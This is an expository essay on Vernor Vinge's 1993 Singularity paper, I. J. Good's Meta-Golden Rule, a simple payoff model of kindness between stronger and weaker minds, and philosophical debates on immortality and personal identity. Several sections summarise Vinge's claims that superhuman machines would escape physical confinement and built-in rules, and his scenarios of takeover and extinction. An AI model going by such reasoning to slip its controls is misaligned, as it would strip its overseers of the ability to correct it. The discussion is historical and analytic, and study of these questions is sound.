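# Vernor Vinge, I. J. Good's Meta-Golden Rule and the Hope for a Benign Singularity

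## What the 1993 essay argues and where the rule appears in it

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* won a Hugo Award in 1993. On March 30 of that year he spoke in Westlake, Ohio, at Vision-21, a symposium on far-off ideas in science and engineering sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, appears in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones and that nobody could prevent this or keep such minds confined. He then asked how bad the result could be, and what the best result would look like.

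Part of Vinge's answer was a rule he credited to I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. Vinge knew it as the Meta-Golden Rule. He could not find where Good had published it, so he paraphrased it: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

### The Singularity and its date

The Singularity is Vinge's name for the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over progress and earlier models of the future stop working. He had been writing about it since a 1983 column in the magazine *Omni*, which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first attempt in print. The word is older. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking in the 1950s about an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, by which von Neumann seems to have meant accelerating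 ordinary technical progress. Vinge thought superhuman minds were essential, and that without them people would get only a glut of riches that they never properly absorbed.

Vinge expects a sudden change by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, since each variation is tested by whether it lives or dies. People can run such tests in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran them much faster still would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. They could also design their own successors, so each generation would arrive more quickly than the last.

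Good had described this runaway in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, and he pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge accepts the runaway but rejects the idea that the machine would be a docile tool. He writes that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". This comparison puts people in the position of the animals, and most of what he says about how machines would treat people follows from it.

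Vinge saw four ways for superhuman intelligence to arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that user and machine count as one superhuman mind, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, and its steady improvement was his main evidence for when this would happen. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. Vinge therefore gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

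The range is more precise than the evidence behind it. Vinge reports a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, where participants disagreed about how far hardware lagged behind the brain. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could make the gap a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubled every eighteen months, a common rule of thumb at the time, the smaller gap would close in about fifteen years and the larger in about fifty. Vinge thought that with the larger gap the Singularity might never come, because hardware progress would level off once people failed to automate the design work.

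In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay with annotations from 2003, Vinge (2013) still found the range reasonable, but he added what he now considered the best argument against the whole idea, which was that nobody might learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. Under that law, every tenfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in ability, without a runaway.

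Vinge also distinguishes two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs much faster. At his example speed-up of a million, a year of thought takes about thirty-two seconds. Strong superhumanity differs from a human mind in kind. Vinge illustrates this with a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He thinks most speculation pictures the weak kind, but that thinking about the strong kind would give the best guesses about the world after the Singularity.

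### Why prohibition, confinement and rules would fail

Vinge raises the question of kindness only because he has already dismissed every means of control he considers. He argues briefly that prohibition would fail. If the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and lived in "deadly fear" of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. His one example of such a ban comes from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*. The argument works well against a ban that one country adopts alone, but for a ban that all the competitors adopt and can check on one another, it also needs the premise that the agreement would break down, which Vinge asserts without arguing for it.

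Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) popularised nanotechnology, had proposed holding superhuman machines behind physical barriers or binding them with rules, so that people could safely examine and use their results. Vinge replies that physical confinement would fail even against weak superhumanity, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to get free.

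Vinge gives a different reply to the idea of building rules into the machine's mind, on the model of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. He argues that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competing people would then favour the more dangerous kind. He offers no evidence for the first claim. Finding out how much a given safeguard reduces ability would require building machines, and if the reduction turned out small, the pressure to drop the safeguard would be small too. His case against prohibition also rests on the second claim, about competition. Anyone who thinks that rivals can bind one another therefore has grounds to doubt both arguments, though not the one about physical confinement.

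Vinge gives up Asimov's picture with some regret. He imagines a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He writes that the world would be full of benevolent gods, and that he might wish to become one.

### The worst case

Vinge then asks how bad the "Post-Human era" could be if the Singularity can't be prevented or confined, and answers "pretty bad". He names physical extinction as one possibility. He also cites Drexler's remark about nanotechnology that governments with such powers might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

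Vinge does not think extinction is necessarily the most frightening outcome. He illustrates something worse with the different ways people relate to animals. A world of superhuman minds would still have plenty of work for minds of about human ability, such as running devices or handling lower functions inside a larger mind. Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* (1985) describes a mind as a collection of simpler agents, and Vinge supposes that a strongly superhuman mind would likewise have some very competent components. Some of these might only process signals, and Vinge compares them to whales. Others might closely resemble people, except for a single-minded devotion to their task that doctors in the 1990s would have treated as madness. None of them need be flesh and blood, but they might still be the nearest thing left to what people now call human.

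This picture is horrifying because something stronger keeps these minds alive to do a job and has shaped them to fit it, whereas extinction would merely get humanity out of the way. Vinge is guessing, and says he has only analogies to go on. But the analogy with animals supports the narrower point that a weaker creature can survive under a stronger one on terms it would never have chosen.

### The two passages on the rule

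Vinge first mentions the Meta-Golden Rule in the section headed "Can the Singularity be Avoided?", in a three-sentence parenthesis immediately after the human-like components. He begins by saying that Good "had something to say about this", and so introduces the rule as advice on how the powerful should treat weaker minds. He adds that at "this late date" the advice may be moot, but does not explain why. He probably meant that, with perhaps only twelve years to go, people had little time left to act on it.

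After paraphrasing the rule, Vinge calls it a "wonderful, paradoxical idea". The ordinary Golden Rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, is obviously useful between equals, who can return a favour. Someone who follows Good's version treats those below them well and hopes for the same from those above, though the two groups may never interact.

Vinge reports that most of his friends did not believe in the rule, and he connects their disbelief with the difficulty of stating its "game-theoretic payoff". In game theory, a payoff is what a player gains or loses from a choice, given what the other players choose. A rabbit cannot repay a person for kindness or punish cruelty, and no superhuman mind has promised to reward people who are good to rabbits. Vinge says only that the payoff is hard to articulate, leaving open whether there is one.

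The parenthesis ends with a remark that puts people in the stronger position. If "we" were able to follow the rule, Vinge writes, that might in some sense bear on how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Humans already have power over weaker minds. If they managed to treat those minds as they would want something stronger to treat them, there would be at least one known case of great power going together with kindness, and a second case would be a little easier to believe in. Vinge hedges the claim heavily, and he should, because the conduct of one species is weak evidence about minds of a different kind. Human conduct can also be evidence against such kindness. A few sentences earlier, Vinge took human treatment of animals as a guide to how badly things might go.

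Right after the parenthesis, Vinge sounds a little more hopeful. He repeats that people cannot prevent the Singularity, but adds that they are the ones who start it, and that small things trigger even the largest avalanche. They can set initial conditions that make the outcome less hostile, though it may not be clear which nudge is right. In his 2003 annotations, he writes that their ability to do this depends on how fast the Singularity happens. In a "hard takeoff", where control passes to superhuman minds within a few hundred hours, planning would be very difficult, and the most nightmarish form might grow out of an arms race between two states. A "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more than a century would leave time for thought and experiment.

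Vinge mentions the rule again in the paper's last paragraph, after a long section on Intelligence Amplification (IA), the enhancement of people to reach superhuman intelligence instead of building a separate AI. By then he is discussing the best future he can imagine, in which minds can grow, copy parts of themselves and merge. He argues that the classical frame of good and evil does not fit such a world because it assumes isolated, unchanging minds connected only by low-bandwidth links. He thinks some notions of ethics would still apply, and he sees "just the glimmerings" of them in Good's rule and perhaps in rules that would tell self from others by the bandwidth of the connection.

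Here he neither restates the rule nor comments on it. Accounts that place the rule only at the end of the essay therefore miss the earlier, fuller passage, which includes the paraphrase, his friends' doubts and the problem of the payoff. The two settings are also in tension, because advice about inferiors and superiors requires separate minds that can be ranked, while the final paragraph is about a world in which separate minds may no longer exist.

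### Versions with and without the rule

Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a shorter version of the essay hosted by Carnegie Mellon University, lacks both mentions of the rule and the note naming Good as its source. According to its opening notice, the original was presented at the symposium and a slightly changed version appeared in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*. The notice doesn't specify which of the two is reproduced there.

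The text on the Carnegie Mellon page is almost certainly the magazine's. The contents list of *Whole Earth Review* (1993) gives the shorter title, at page 88. An electronic copy of the magazine article, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) with an introduction by the writer and editor Stewart Brand, has the same body text as the Carnegie Mellon page, including typing errors such as "predic ted". Both are electronic copies, so the printed page could differ, but there is no sign that it does.

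The magazine's readers therefore did not see the rule. Brand says that Vinge revised the symposium paper himself before sending it in, but gives no reason for the changes. The many other cuts included the willing slave, the whales, and the quotation from *Dune*. The only hint of a future ethics left in the final paragraph was the mention of bandwidth.

The 2013 reprint in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* restores the first passage about the rule, again after the worst case but now as its own paragraph. Vinge is less sure of the attribution there, writing "I believe" and admitting that he cannot find the reference, and the remark that the advice may be moot is gone. His comments on the paradox, his friends, the payoff and the plausibility of kindness are the same as in 1993. The closing mention of the rule is still missing.

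## Where the Meta-Golden Rule came from and whether it gives the strong a reason to be kind

Vinge's only evidence that the rule was Good's is his own memory. In the note where the reference should be, Vinge writes "Help!" and says he clearly recalls hearing about the rule sometime in the 1960s. He was paraphrasing, about thirty years later, something he may never have seen in print. When he asked around on the internet, he found only related work by Andrew Haley and G. Harry Stine on law between humans and extraterrestrials.

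### Good's extraterrestrials

Good was writing about extraterrestrials in those same years. He wrote "The Human Preserve" for a symposium in May 1964, then "Life Outside the Earth" (1965), "The Cosmic Club" (1968) and "The Chief Entities" (1969). Their dates and subject make them the most likely places to find the rule. Good's *The Chief Entities* (1980), a revised text of the last one, does not state the rule, but it describes a world in which the rule would be sensible advice.

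I. J. Good argues that the galaxy probably has at least a billion planetary systems, and that nearly every civilisation with human-level technology developed it millions of years ago. He thinks most of them then destroyed themselves or used up their planets, but guesses that at least a tenth achieved a planetary government, and that at least a tenth of those looked far enough ahead to save their resources. Even one surviving civilisation would be enough, because beings who hardly ever die could colonise the whole galaxy. Good calls the survivors the Chief Entities, who may be animals, machines or hybrids. He infers that they are peaceful because they have not annihilated humanity, but this is weak evidence, since humanity would also have survived in an empty galaxy. He suggests that humans may be part of a galactic zoo, and doesn't think they should complain, since "it is better to live on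 a preserve than in a jungle". The Chief Entities would then keep quiet because humans may be good material for doctoral theses, and intervening would bias the statistics.

In this essay, Good also gives humans inferiors of their own, elaborate cogwheel machines that people find living on the back of the moon. If the machines seemed dangerous to colonists, people would be tempted to destroy most of them and keep a few captive for research, and would do so with a better conscience if they believed the machines were not conscious. People who live on a comfortable preserve would then be running a much nastier one. Good expects fear of retaliation to decide galactic politics more than ethics does, "until we reach cosmic maturity". He discusses the machines, humans and humans' superiors, but never says that humans should treat the machines as they would want their own superiors to treat them.

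Good's own index to his publications, the *Subject Index of the Good Thinking Bibliography* (2003), is detailed enough to have a heading for beer and spherical trigonometry. Under "golden" it lists only the golden ratio, and under "meta" nothing closer than metalanguage and metaphysics. It covers most of the pieces on extraterrestrials as well as *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), a collection of half-formed ideas that Good edited. If a moral rule with a catchy name appeared in any of them, it would probably have a heading. The index does have an entry for the rights of slaves, animals and machines, but it refers to a paper on ethical machines from the early 1980s, which is too late to be what Vinge remembered.

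The index leaves out whatever Good reprinted in *Good Thinking*, his later work, and anything he said only in conversation. No published statement of the rule by Good has turned up, so the attribution, though plausible, rests on Vinge's word.

### Seneca's letter on slaves

Whoever named the Meta-Golden Rule, the Roman philosopher Seneca gave the same advice in the first century, in his forty-seventh letter to Lucilius, which is about how to treat slaves. Richard Gummere's 1917 translation reads "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your betters." Only the last word differs from Vinge's paraphrase. Good may have quoted Seneca and added a new name, or Vinge may have remembered the idea from one place and the words from another. The similar wording could also be a coincidence, because it is a natural way to translate the Latin.

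Seneca, unlike Vinge, gives the strong a reason to be kind, because they may lose their power. He imagines a slave-owner who protests that he has no master, and answers that the man is still young and may yet get one. Hecuba was a queen and Croesus a king before they became captives, and Plato was said to have been sold as a slave. Seneca also reports seeing the former master of Callistus, a freed slave who had become powerful at the imperial court, stand in line at Callistus's door. The master, who had once put Callistus up for sale, was turned away while others went in.

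### Whose wishes count

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Golden Rule*, the ordinary Golden Rule had a "highly circumscribed social scope" in the cultures it came from. Among the versions that Freitas (1979) collected in *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, Aristotle's covers only friends, but one from a Jain scripture covers all living creatures. So nothing in the idea itself limits it to equals, and only the hope of a returned favour depends on equality. Bill Hibbard, in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, warns that intelligent machines could end the "roughly equal distribution of intelligence" among people. If that happened, the hope of a returned favour would weaken too.

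Good's rule brings in a third party, a being as far above us as we are above a dog. Someone deciding how to treat the dog can ask how they would want that being to treat them, and does not need to imagine being the dog.

Both rules still take the agent's own wishes as the guide. Haley, a Washington lawyer, attacked that assumption in 1956 at the International Astronautical Congress in Rome. According to *Time*, he said that people might meet "sapient beings different in kind" and would have to treat them as those beings desired. He called the law between such beings metalaw. As Freitas recounts it, Haley argued that two species would differ in body, mind and society, so treating the other as one would like to be treated could destroy it. The idea was still in circulation in 1964, when *Science News* published *Golden Rule Invalid in Space*. By then "meta" and "Golden Rule" had been linked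 for some years, and part of what Vinge remembered may have been Haley's idea.

Haley's rule also has problems. S. W. Greenwood, whom Freitas quotes, objected that it requires people to do whatever an alien wants, including handing over their vehicle, equipment and crew. George Robinson, a space lawyer at McGill University, asked who would decide what counts as an injury to a being of another kind. Even finding out what a weaker society wants requires contact with it, which can do damage.

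Under Good's rule the alien cannot get the crew just by wanting it. But the rule has the opposite weakness, because everything depends on what the stronger mind would want for itself. A mind that would not object to its superiors switching it off, or taking it apart for study, could do the same to people and still be following the rule. A more general reading partly fixes this, since most minds that have wishes would want a superior to find out what those wishes are and give them some weight. Read that way, Good's rule includes much of Haley's point without obliging anyone to give others whatever they want. It still gives no protection from a mind that has no preferences about its own treatment.

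### What kindness would have to buy

Vinge offered no model of the payoff. Here is a simple one, as an illustration. An agent in the middle can treat a weaker mind well or badly, and there may or may not be a stronger mind above them both. Four quantities matter:

- c is what kindness to the weaker mind costs the agent.
- p is the probability that the superior exists.
- b is what the superior's kindness would be worth to the agent.
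- D is how much likelier the superior is to be kind if the agent was kind.

Let k be the chance that the superior is kind to an agent who was unkind. An unkind agent can then expect p × k × b. A kind one can expect p × (k + D) × b, minus the cost c. Subtracting one from the other leaves a short condition, under which kindness pays if

p × D × b > c.

Suppose being kind means giving up 1 unit of value, the superior's kindness is worth 1,000 units, and the chance that there is a superior is one in ten. Then D must exceed 0.01, so being kind would have to raise the chance of receiving kindness from, say, 30% to more than 31%. If the chance of a superior were only one in a thousand, D would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

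The term k has dropped out, so how kind superiors are in general makes no difference to the agent's decision. A superior that is kind to everybody gives the agent no reason to be kind, and neither does one that is kind to nobody. The payoff depends entirely on whether the superior's conduct correlates with the agent's.

Imagining a larger reward is not enough either. A high enough b would justify any sacrifice as long as D is positive. But it is just as easy to imagine a superior who rewards cruelty, which would make D negative. The argument works only if there is a reason to think that kindness toward inferiors is connected to kindness from superiors.

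### The weak may become strong

Seneca's examples differ on this point. Callistus knew who had sold him, so his old master's conduct affected how Callistus later treated him. Hecuba's captors had no interest in how she had treated her own slaves. Her story is a reason to raise the estimate of p, the chance of ending up in somebody's power, but not the estimate of D. It might well make a slave-owner kinder by making the slave's position easier to imagine, but that would be sympathy, which does not need a payoff.

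Freitas describes the same danger for whole civilisations. A society that destroys every alien ship it meets, and then goes after the aliens' home planet, will someday attack a civilisation too strong for it. This is a good reason to leave strangers alone when their strength is unknown, but it isn't a reason to spare rabbits, which are known to be weak.

Reversal is more likely when the weaker party is growing more capable, as the machines people now build are. In Vinge's runaway, the machines would face this prospect too. Each generation designs a more capable one, so every generation except the last can be nearly certain of having a superior, which makes p high. But a machine that wanted good treatment from its successor could seek it more directly by designing the successor to treat its maker well than by being kind to humans. Kindness to humans would help only if the successor drew conclusions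 from it, for instance about whether its maker deserved loyalty.

### Something may be watching

A superior might already be present but hidden, as the Chief Entities are. Good had little doubt that they had observed humanity regularly since it began using radio. He also thought they would have to show themselves soon after people built an ultraintelligent machine, because humans might otherwise become "obstreperous". Observers with that worry would find it useful to know how humans had behaved when they were the stronger party.

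Nick Bostrom's paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" (2003) offers a different kind of hidden superior. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued that at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations at the human stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, almost none of those that can run them choose to, or people like us are almost certainly living in one. The argument does not establish the third, and Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three, which would make p about a third. With the same cost and benefit as before, D would then need to exceed only 0.003.

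Bostrom also saw that this could matter for ethics. The simulators might themselves be simulated, and nobody could be sure of being at the bottom level of reality, which has no simulator behind it. Everyone would therefore have to consider that a simulator might reward or punish their actions, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the civilisation at the bottom level would have this reason to behave well, which would strengthen everyone else's. This is about as close as anyone has come to stating the benefit of following the rule, which Vinge could not state.

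But nobody knows what the watchers want. Historians running a simulation might care only about accuracy, and scientists might stop paying attention to a world that became too peaceful. If there are watchers, they have so far let cruelty go on without visible penalty. Good's explanation for their silence is that intervening would spoil the data, which suggests they would not hand out rewards during the study either.

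In "AI Creation and the Cosmic Host" (2024), Bostrom widens the class of possible superiors. His cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale, and it might consist of alien civilisations, simulators or gods. He argues that people have moral and prudential reasons to respect the host's norms, and recommends humility because humans know so little about them. Widening the class makes it more likely that some superior exists, but it gives less support to D, because the host's norms might have nothing to do with the weak.

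### Similar minds may choose alike

The remaining reason to be kind requires neither contact nor surveillance. In his *Scientific American* column in 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed an idea he called superrationality. He applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, yet all of them do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. Hofstadter argued that if the players are all rational and know it, they will reach the same answer. Since either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect, he concluded that a rational player should cooperate.

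Something similar might hold between levels. A superior that suspects there is something above it faces the same question about humans that humans face about animals. If it reasons as humans do, then people who decide to be kind gain some evidence that it will be kind too, so D is positive even though the superior never hears of them.

This step fails under causal decision theory, which holds that a choice is rational if it brings about the best results and that correlations the choice does not cause should carry no weight. Human kindness has no influence on what an isolated superior does, so the D that matters is zero, and humans give something up by being kind and get nothing in return. A causal decision theorist can still accept Vinge's hint that human kindness would be encouraging evidence about the strong in general, but would not treat the wish for such evidence as a reason to be kind.

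Even if Hofstadter is right, the question remains how similar the minds are. He tried the dilemma on twenty friends, with each person's single choice counting against all nineteen others. Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15, when they could all have had $57. If clever people who know the same man do not reason alike, a human and a strongly superhuman mind are very unlikely to. Vinge compared a dog with a person, and how a dog treats cats does not predict how its owner will treat the dog. The model requires a D of only about 0.01, so a faint resemblance might be enough, but it is hard to see how anyone would establish even that.

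### The view from the top

Suppose that a tower of minds all know their ranks and care only about payoffs. The mind at the top has nothing to gain from kindness, so it will be unkind whatever the others have done. D is therefore zero for the mind just below it, which has no reason to be kind either. The same reasoning applies to every mind further down. Bostrom's circle therefore works only while no mind can be sure that it is at the top.

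With a cost of 1, a benefit of 1,000 and D at 0.01, the reason to be kind disappears once a mind puts the chance of a superior at a tenth or less, so the mind needn't be certain that it has none. A very powerful mind would also be better than anyone else at looking for signs of a superior, and would lower its estimate if it found none. The minds whose kindness matters most to everybody else would then have the weakest prudential reason to show it. The chain could still hold if the top mind cared, for reasons of its own, how those below it treat one another. In that case the kindness would originate in the top mind's goodwill, and the rule would only pass it down.

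Humans are the only middle tier whose conduct we can examine, and their record is poor. Freitas calls the history of human expansion "a sordid tale of subjugation, colonization and exploitation". Europeans took people from other continents home and put them on display, and he also gives African and Asian examples of peoples driving out weaker ones. Some people have always objected to how humans treat animals. J. Howard Moore, an American teacher and moral philosopher, argued in *How Vegetarians Observe the Golden Rule* (1901) that the rule should extend beyond creatures with one's own anatomy. People now kill tens of billions of land animals a year for food, so he has not persuaded the majority.

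This record casts doubt on whether the payoff argument would move the strong, but it does not refute the argument, which is about what they have reason to do. For much of history most people have believed in an immensely powerful superior who watches them and cares about mercy, which in the model's terms means a p close to 1 and an enormous b. They still kept slaves and slaughtered animals. Many of them also believed that this superior had given them the animals to use, and for them D is zero.

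## The best outcome Vinge could imagine: immortality, merging and the end of the fixed self

Vinge's best case depends less on the kindness of strangers, because in it the superhuman minds used to be people. Near the end of the 1993 essay, Vinge supposes that "we could tailor the Singularity" and lists what people would then ask for:

- Humans would become their own successors.
- Injustice might still occur, but the new minds' knowledge of their roots would temper it.
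- The unaltered, meaning people who stay as they are after others have become superhuman, would enjoy benign treatment.
- There would be a golden age, and progress would continue through it.
- People would live for ever, or at least for as long as they could make the universe last.

Most of this depends on humans becoming the successors. A mind that had once been a person would remember being weak, which nobody can assume about a machine. Vinge still doesn't expect unaltered humans to stay in charge. He suggests giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", a faked version of the willing slave he was sorry to give up earlier in the essay. He doesn't ask whether this would be kind. Under the Meta-Golden Rule, it would be acceptable only if the godlike minds would want their own superiors to humour them in the same way, and many people would rather know who is in charge.

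Vinge takes the idea of a golden age from Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist who predicted in 1969 that progress would soon end in comfort unless something more intelligent than humans appeared. For the very long life, he cites the physicist Freeman Dyson, who calculated in 1979 that life in an ever-expanding universe could think forever on a finite supply of energy by thinking more and more slowly. Astronomers have since found that the expansion is speeding up, which makes Dyson's scheme look much less workable.

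### Intelligence Amplification and its dangers

Humans can become their own successors only through intelligence amplification (IA). Vinge thought this was probably easier than building an AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and people can add to a mind without first understanding what it is. He also thought IA had quietly begun, since every improvement in how people find and share information adds to natural intelligence. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

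Many of Vinge's proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and decision-support software to take guidance from its user as well as give advice. When he reread Good's 1965 paper to annotate the essay, he found that Good had already proposed such chess teams and had guessed that a symbiosis of people and machines might come before the ultraintelligent machine.

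In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained more fully why IA attracted him. He argued that amplified researchers might be able to keep up as the runaway approached. They might not slow the runaway down, but they could at least think about what was happening and perhaps control some of it. The internet could also bring in very large numbers of other thoughtful people.

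Vinge had hoped in 1993 that intelligence amplification (IA) would offer "clearly safer approaches", but he didn't find them. He was sure only that IA deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to see competition as deadly, even in a world where the losers can copy the winners' tricks or join their enterprises. He thought a creature built from scratch, without that history, might be much more benign.

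This weakens the hope that knowledge of their roots would make the new minds more just, since the rivalry is part of those roots. Vinge's friend Mike Gannis made the same case against IA. He said that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only one person to go first, and patted his own chest. Vinge accepted the argument, though not Gannis's choice of himself, and suggested two ways to reduce the danger. He wanted much more encouragement for public research on IA, because secret military research would go on regardless. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit, because humanity as a whole is already wiser than any single human.

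Both measures make a small elite less likely, but they do little to reduce the rivalry, which would exist among a billion amplified people as surely as among ten. Building a machine from scratch is not obviously better, because one that did not inherit human aggression would not inherit human sympathy either.

Vinge also did not think IA was the most likely path. In *Singularity*, a message to a 1998 online debate about the Singularity organised by the economist Robin Hanson, Vinge (1998) ranked the outcomes he would bet on. He put a very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems first and no Singularity second. IA tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea of humanity and its technology as one compound creature.

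### Why endless life needs a growing mind

Vinge thinks that even the kindest version of this future has "intimidating" philosophical problems, and he begins with immortality. His argument has four steps:

1. A mind that stays at the same capacity can't live for ever, because within a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person.
2. So a mind that is to live indefinitely must grow.
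3. Once it has grown enough and looks back, it may have little fellow-feeling with the mind it used to be, even though it is everything that mind was and vastly more.
4. So even one person's survival resembles new life growing gradually out of old life.

The comparison with new life comes from two biologists. A. G. Cairns-Smith speculated that life began as an addition to something more primitive that was based on growing crystals. Lynn Margulis argued that partnership between organisms has been a great driving force in evolution.

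The first step is wrong if taken literally. Suppose a mind can store 10^15 bits. Each bit has two possible states, so the whole store has 2^(10^15), or about 10^(3 × 10^14), a number with some three hundred trillion digits. If the mind changed state a million billion times a second for five thousand years, it would pass through only about 10^26 of them. A sealed machine that followed fixed rules would eventually repeat itself, but it need not do so within thousands of years. A person also keeps receiving new information from outside, which can break up a loop.

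The claim must therefore be psychological. Vinge seems to think that a mind of a given size has a limited repertoire of interests, jokes and ways of solving problems, and that it would use these up long before it ran out of states. That is plausible, but nobody has lived long enough to test it. Old people do repeat themselves, but their brains are also ageing. Vinge himself later made this point in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). There he called research into longer life possibly one of the most important undertakings for humanity's long-term safety, because people who expect to be alive in five hundred years will naturally plan that far ahead. He rejected the idea that they would deaden society, because "we have no idea what young very old people are like". If so, the figure of a few thousand years is also a guess.

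In his message to the debate, Vinge wrote that running uploads, which are human minds copied into computers, at higher speeds would not make them greater within themselves. Even an immortal upload would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint". An upload sped up a million times would live through three thousand years in about twenty-six hours. In his essay, Vinge estimated that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years of its own time.

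A fixed store does have a different problem, because it eventually fills up. If the mind kept a thousand bits from every second, 10^15 bits would last about 32,000 years. After that, the mind would have to discard old memories to keep new ones. Dyson made this objection in the 1979 paper that Vinge cites. He thought immortality was hardly worth having if people had to erase all trace of their origins to make room for new experience, and he wanted memory to grow without limit. His objection supports Vinge's second step better than the tape loop does. It also means that staying the same size would not protect the original self, because a mind that never grew would eventually forget its early life.

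### Williams on boredom

The English philosopher Bernard Williams had made a similar argument in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after a Karel Čapek play about a woman who has taken an elixir of life. She has been 42 for three hundred years and finds everything joyless, so she stops taking the elixir and dies. Williams thought anyone who lived long enough would face the same problem. If her character stays the same, everything that could matter to someone of that character will eventually have happened to her. If it changes enough to make life fresh again, it is unclear why she should regard the later person's life as the future she was hoping for.

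Vinge faces the same choice and takes the second option, accepting the change that Williams thought would spoil the prize.

One reply to Williams is that forgetting could prevent boredom. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *goldfish pool immortality* (2014) quotes a scene about ornamental carp that supposedly remember only the last thirty seconds. They swim round the same small pool, always surprised by it, and fish they have known for a century seem like strangers. With a bad enough memory, even the pleasure of meeting someone for the first time can be repeated. But this prevents boredom by accepting Vinge's tape loop. Vinge was complaining about how such a life looks from outside, and that complaint applies even if the carp don't mind the repetition.

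Forgetting also has a drawback. Edelman (2018), in *Identity, Immortality, Happiness*, argues that an agent in a changing world has to learn from its past to predict its future, and that a drive to seek novelty helps it learn. In his view, this accumulated experience, which the agent is driven to keep expanding, is a significant part of its identity. Such a mind could not become a contented carp without giving up part of itself, and if it kept everything, it would need the growing store that Vinge and Dyson wanted.

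There may be ways to escape boredom without forgetting so much. In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman allows that someone might find an endless series of projects that suit their personality, find a single project that stays interesting forever, or return to old projects after forgetting them. Each possibility depends on traits that people cannot judge well in themselves, so Gorman concludes that nobody can be confident of enjoying an endless life. This does not settle whether Williams was right that everyone would fail to enjoy one.

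In *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, Mitchell-Yellin identifies a different threat. If people are kept going by the things they value, rather than by a stock of desires to satisfy, then the most pressing danger is that the world will stop offering those things. This seems especially relevant to Vinge's unaltered people. Someone who loved doing mathematics might never tire of it, but after the Singularity there could be nothing left for a human mathematician to discover first.

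### Parfit on survival without identity

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason not to worry about becoming somebody else. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons putting each half of his brain into a different body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. They could not both be Parfit, since they were two people, and there was no reason to pick one over the other. Yet the outcome seemed about as good for him as ordinary survival. He concluded that what matters is whether someone in the future has the right psychological links to the person now, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, and not whether they are the same person.

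These links come in degrees. Parfit distinguished connectedness, which means having many direct links, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of them. Suppose a person keeps nine-tenths of their direct links over each century. After a thousand years about 35% remain, and after ten thousand years about 0.003%, although the chain has never broken. Parfit's view makes Vinge's growing mind much less paradoxical, because the question of whether it is still the same person need not have a yes-or-no answer.

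It is less comforting about the million-year life. If direct links give people their reason to care about their future, then on these numbers someone today has almost no special reason to look forward to what they will be in ten thousand years. There may be more reason in Vinge's picture, because his later being "would be everything the original was". If it remembered everything, many of the links would survive, though the original's memories would be a tiny part of what it knew. It is unclear how much fellow-feeling the later being would have for the original. An adult may remember wanting to be a train driver at five, and feel fond of the child, without feeling any obligation to drive trains.

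Other philosophers reject Parfit's first step. Mark Johnston replied that splitting a person in two is so unusual that it may be reasonable to extend one's concern to both resulting people without concluding that identity never mattered in ordinary life. Someone who agrees with Johnston can still ask whether the being at the end of Vinge's process would be them, and refuse to undergo it if the answer is no.

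### The rule inside one life

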